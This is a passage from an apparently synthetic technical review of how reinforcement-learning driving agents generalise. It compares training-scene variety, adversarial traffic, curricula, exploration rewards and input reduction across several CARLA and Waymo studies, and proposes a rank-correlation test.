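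The agent with targeted training passed 90.3% of new free-flow scenes, while the agent trained on free-flow traffic passed 78.4%. On new targeted scenes, they passed 86.5% and 69.6%, respectively. The ranking was the same with a second learning algorithm. Resemblance between the training and test scenes evidently mattered less than how often the agent had to react during training. The researchers suggest that many free-flow scenes are "relatively monotonous", with few interactions between cars.

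They then kept the number of scenes constant and changed what varied between them. The pass rate was 73.8% when only the maps varied, 87.2% when only the traffic behaviour varied, and 86.5% when both did. Map variety seems to have helped less here than in the PGDrive experiments, where additional maps closed the gap, because TRAVL's candidate trajectories already follow the lanes. The agent therefore has little to learn about steering around an unfamiliar bend. An engineer choosing new training scenes should vary whatever the agent still has to learn.

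Zhang and colleagues measured collisions, progress and the distance to other cars, but not trajectory variety. They also don't report scores on the training scenes, so the generalisation gap is unknown. Progress is a poor substitute for variety here, since targeted training reduced TRAVL's progress on free-flow tests from 229 to 172 metres but increased the other agent's from 146 to 231.

In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring variety because they report how much average speed differed between drives. They trained camera-based agents with PPO at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. One agent practised on a fixed set of scenes, another on randomly generated ones, and a third on a curriculum set by a separate program, the teacher. The teacher stored up to 1,000 scenes and favoured those where the agent's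 returns exceeded its own predictions, a sign that the agent could still learn from them. It also edited these scenes, for instance by adding a vehicle or changing the agent's destination.

All three agents trained for the same number of steps and then drove through junctions they had never seen, at three levels of traffic:

| Training scenes | Success in light, medium and heavy traffic | Average speed in light traffic | Standard deviation |
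|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45%, 31%, 16% | 3.14 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Random | 71%, 55%, 35% | 2.18 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Curriculum | 80%, 68%, 56% | 2.34 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The fixed-scene agent stayed closest to the desired speed of 3 m/s, and even in light traffic it crashed in 53% of drives, compared with 20% for the curriculum agent. This is consistent with an agent that holds its speed regardless of traffic. However, the agent that did worst on new junctions had the highest standard deviation of speed, which is evidence against this.

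Neither number is conclusive. An early crash can make a drive's average speed unusually high or low, which would widen the fixed-scene agent's distribution. The curriculum agent might slow down and speed up at the right moments in every drive and still average about 2.3 m/s each time. Speed profiles would distinguish these cases, but Abouelazm and colleagues report only averages. They also give no success rates for the training scenes, so generally poor driving could account for some of the fixed-scene agent's failures.

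### Aggressive traffic and changing mixtures

Deliberately hostile traffic is another way to make an agent react, though the agent may then learn to handle only one kind of hostility. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested for this. Their generator, SAGE, alters the path of a nearby car in a recorded Waymo scene. It blends the weights of two networks, one tuned for realistic driving and the other for provoking collisions:

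θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_realistic + λθ_aggressive.

During training, λ and the share of hostile scenes rise gradually. The researchers compared the resulting agent with agents trained on plain recordings, on a rule-based attacker, and on CAT, an earlier generator of dangerous traffic. They then tested each agent against all three attackers. The table gives collision rates:

| Agent trained with | SAGE traffic | CAT traffic | Rule-based attacker |
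|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacker | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Recordings only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

The agent in the last row serves roughly as a reference driver. It trained with none of the attackers and collided about equally often with each, so the three test sets seem similarly difficult. The CAT-trained agent's collision rate rises by 9 points when it moves from CAT traffic to the rule-based attacker, so some of what it learned was probably specific to CAT. The SAGE-trained agent's rate rises by less than 3 points for the same move. The reported uncertainties are mostly 2 to 5 points either way, so only the larger differences mean much.

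The agent trained against the rule-based attacker had few collisions, but in SAGE traffic it drove a third slower than the SAGE-trained agent and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 69%. Part of its low collision rate therefore looks like the result of general caution. Nie and colleagues report average speed and jerk but don't compare paths or speeds between scenes. That comparison would show whether the agent slowed down everywhere or only near a threat.

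The mixture of scenes can also change during training. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a kind of artificial evolution to search for a good sequence of mixtures. They started with 400 Waymo recordings and generated about 2,200 variants, some with different traffic layouts and others more dangerous. In each of 12 generations, they trained one policy on each of ten candidate mixtures for 25,000 steps. The next generation started with the network weights of the policies that drove best and with recombined and altered versions of their mixtures.

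The researchers used the winners to derive a fixed six-stage programme in which danger doesn't simply increase from stage to stage. It begins with dense traffic on simple roads and moves through smooth driving, fast interactions, complicated road edges and wide safety margins to a calm final stage.

Agents trained from scratch on this programme succeeded in 85.4% of held-out Waymo scenes, compared with 79.6% for agents trained on the recordings alone. With five runs of each, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. In scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, the rates were 69.2% and 65.5%, and the interval runs from about −2 to 9 points, so this improvement could be due to chance. The researchers had used other nuScenes scenes to choose the winning mixtures, so this is a weaker test than a wholly new dataset would be.

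In a single run, a policy trained on random draws from the same enlarged pool of scenes succeeded in 70% of the Waymo scenes and 57% of the nuScenes ones, below the averages for agents trained on plain recordings. More varied scenes therefore don't always improve training. Ye and colleagues describe the variety of the training scenes using nine features, such as traffic density and initial speed, but they don't apply the same analysis to the agents' driving.

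### More scenes and a reward for exploration

With enough training scenes, the generalisation gap can almost disappear. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play on thousands of Waymo scenes in *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play*. The agents reached their goals in 99.8% of 10,000 held-out scenes. Completion on the training scenes cannot exceed 100%, so the gap in completion was at most 0.2 percentage points.

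Even a completion rate that high doesn't measure how the cars drove. The self-play policy described earlier also generalised well, although it drove far faster than the recorded human drivers. Strange speeds may not cause failures in short recorded scenes.

Exploration changes what the agent tries instead of what the simulator supplies. The agent in *InDRiVE* spent its first 500,000 steps in CARLA's Town01 with no driving reward at all. Eight small networks predicted what would happen next, and the agent earned a reward for reaching situations where they disagreed:

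r = (1/d) Σᵢ Varₖ(ŝₖᵢ),

where ŝₖᵢ is network k's prediction of the i-th of d features of the next state. The researchers compared this with two other exploration rewards. ICM (the intrinsic curiosity module) rewards errors in predicting the next state, and RND (random network distillation) rewards states that a network has not yet learned to recognise. They then froze each agent and tested it on four routes in Town01 and four in Town02, which was new to it.

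| Agent | Success in Town01 | Success in Town02 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement reward | 75.7% | 73.2% | 2.5 |
| ICM | 62.6% | 48.6% | 14.0 |
| RND | 68.6% | 55.8% | 12.8 |
| Disagreement, then 10,000 steps of lane following | 97.6% | 93.7% | 3.9 |
| RND, then 10,000 steps of lane following | 95.7% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| Lane-following reward throughout | 100.0% | 89.0% | 11.0 |

The last agent practised lane following for 510,000 steps. It was perfect in the training town but lost 11 points in the new one, Town02, where both agents that had explored first did better after brief task training. This is good evidence that exploration can reduce overfitting to a town, but it didn't do so reliably. In a second task, avoiding collisions, the agent trained on the task throughout had a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the disagreement agent, 4.9 for RND and 7.9 for ICM.

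*InDRiVE* doesn't measure whether the disagreement agent generalised because it drove in more varied ways. The exploration reward encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar situations during training, but an agent can respond to many different situations with the same few maneuvers. The controls also limited how much the agents' speed could vary, because they had three throttle settings and no brake. The agents received no route instructions, so the success rates measure cornering and lane keeping on set roads rather than navigation.

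### Longer training and less information

More training on the same scenes can undo an improvement. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained a vision-language planner that imitated recorded drives, using PPO in CARLA. At each decision, the planner chose from seven speed instructions, such as "slow down", and six direction instructions, and a second part of the model turned the choice into a trajectory. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for an infraction such as a collision or running a red light.

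The imitation-trained planner succeeded on 49.30% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. One pass (epoch) of reinforcement learning made it worse, two raised the success rate to 55.09%, and further training lowered it to 45.12%. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting, in which the policy overfits to its recent experience and loses some of its earlier understanding of scenes.

That is plausible, since the extra training used only 44 routes. Confirming it would require the success rate on those routes at each stage. If that rate kept rising while the benchmark result fell, overfitting would be the likely cause. If both fell, the training had probably become unstable. The researchers show that the 44 routes cover a similar mix of skills to the 220, but this doesn't establish that the two sets are separate.

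Fu and colleagues also compared two additions to PPO that affect variety. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for unpredictable choices, while a KL penalty keeps its choices close to those of the imitation policy. Plain PPO succeeded on 46.73% of routes, PPO with the bonus on 49.24% and PPO with the penalty on 55.09%. With the bonus, the planner did about as well as it had after imitation learning alone. The researchers conclude that too much randomness is unhelpful when the car has a definite goal. But they didn't measure how varied the resulting drives were, and the penalty's 5.85-point lead over the bonus is only about 13 of the 220 routes.

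Removing information can also improve driving on test routes. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* describes an imitation-trained planner that reads an overhead grid of 100 by 100 cells, computed from camera images. Its success rate on Bench2Drive was 36.36%. Cutting off the sides of the grid and merging the remaining cells in blocks of 4 by 4 raised the rate to 57.43%. Blocks of 5 by 5 were too coarse, and the rate fell to 40.91%.

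The researchers suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised visual landmarks. Its attention maps showed sharp peaks in distant or irrelevant places, although attention is uncertain evidence of what a network relies on. They got more convincing evidence by hiding the sides of the grid during testing, without retraining the network, which then succeeded on 41.37% of routes.

None of this involved more varied training scenes or more exploration. The error in reproducing recorded trajectories fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so comparing only planned paths with recorded ones would not have revealed the improvement. If the tests in the previous section show that an agent relies on scenery, removing it may be a more direct remedy than trying to make the agent's driving more varied.

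### High and low variety with large and small gaps

Each combination of variety and generalisation gap has at least one plausible case:

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| High variety | Maze agents that learned a separate solution for each of 10 training mazes and scored below zero on new ones | Curious-VLA, with endpoints 1.42 metres apart and a gap of about 1.3 points |
| Low variety | PlanT 2.0, which planned nearly the same lane change at different distances from an obstacle and fell from 85% to 58% success when familiar routes changed | Agents that settled at almost zero speed under a penalty-only reward and so reach no destination on any road |

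The cases don't all measure the same thing. The maze agents show between-scene variety, since they had to take different paths through different mazes, while Curious-VLA's figure measures within-scene variety. PlanT 2.0 learned from recordings, and its drop isn't strictly a generalisation gap. No single experiment has filled all four cells with driving agents trained on reward.

Retraining can move an agent between the cells in ways that a single measurement would miss. If an engineer adds an entropy bonus and the agent starts to weave, it moves from low to high variety while the generalisation gap stays large. If a new penalty makes the agent overly cautious, the gap may shrink only because the agent now fails in training too. The engineer therefore needs to repeat all the measurements after any change.

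### The missing correlation test

A few striking cases can't show how well variety predicts generalisation. For that, researchers would have to train many agents, rank them by between-scene variety and by success on held-out scenes, and check how well the rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this with one number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

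None of the studies above reports this correlation or measures between-scene variety. The closest data are for the five planners in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*. Ordered from least to most spread, their test-score ranks are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5, where 1 is the lowest score. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Chance would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orderings give 0.7 or more. Four of the five planners are also versions of the same model.

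A proper test would need far more agents. Even if variety and success were unrelated, ρ would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n agents. Values up to about 0.45 in either direction could easily arise by chance with 20 agents, and up to about 0.2 with 100. Snapshots from one training run shouldn't count as separate agents, because they share most of their history. The study of right turns by Shiroshita and colleagues had 14,400 snapshots, but they came from only 96 runs of 150 snapshots each.

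The researchers should include only agents that pass, say, 90% of their training scenes. Policies that have barely learned to drive tend to produce trajectories with little variety and to fail often, so including them would inflate the correlation between variety and generalisation.

The number of training maps could also create a misleading correlation. Suppose every agent trained on 10 maps drives monotonously and succeeds in about half the held-out scenes, while every agent trained on 1,000 maps adapts its speed and succeeds in 90%. Variety would predict success very well across all the agents, but it might predict nothing among agents trained on the same number of maps. In that case, an engineer could learn as much from the number of maps as from the trajectories. The correlation within each group shows whether looking at trajectories adds anything.

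The researchers would also have to choose whether to measure variety on training scenes or new ones. Variety is most useful as an early warning when it is measured on training scenes, before anyone has run a held-out test. But an agent that has memorised each training junction separately looks versatile on those scenes. Measuring variety on new scenes avoids that problem, but a tester who has those runs can count the agent's successes directly. Measuring variety on both would show how much predictive value is lost by relying on training scenes alone.

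This test could be practical to run. The PGDrive experiments trained 70 agents, using seven different numbers of training maps, two algorithms and five repeats of each combination, and measured their success rates on both training and unseen maps. Repeating the experiments while logging speed and position would supply almost everything the test requires, including ten agents for each number of training maps.
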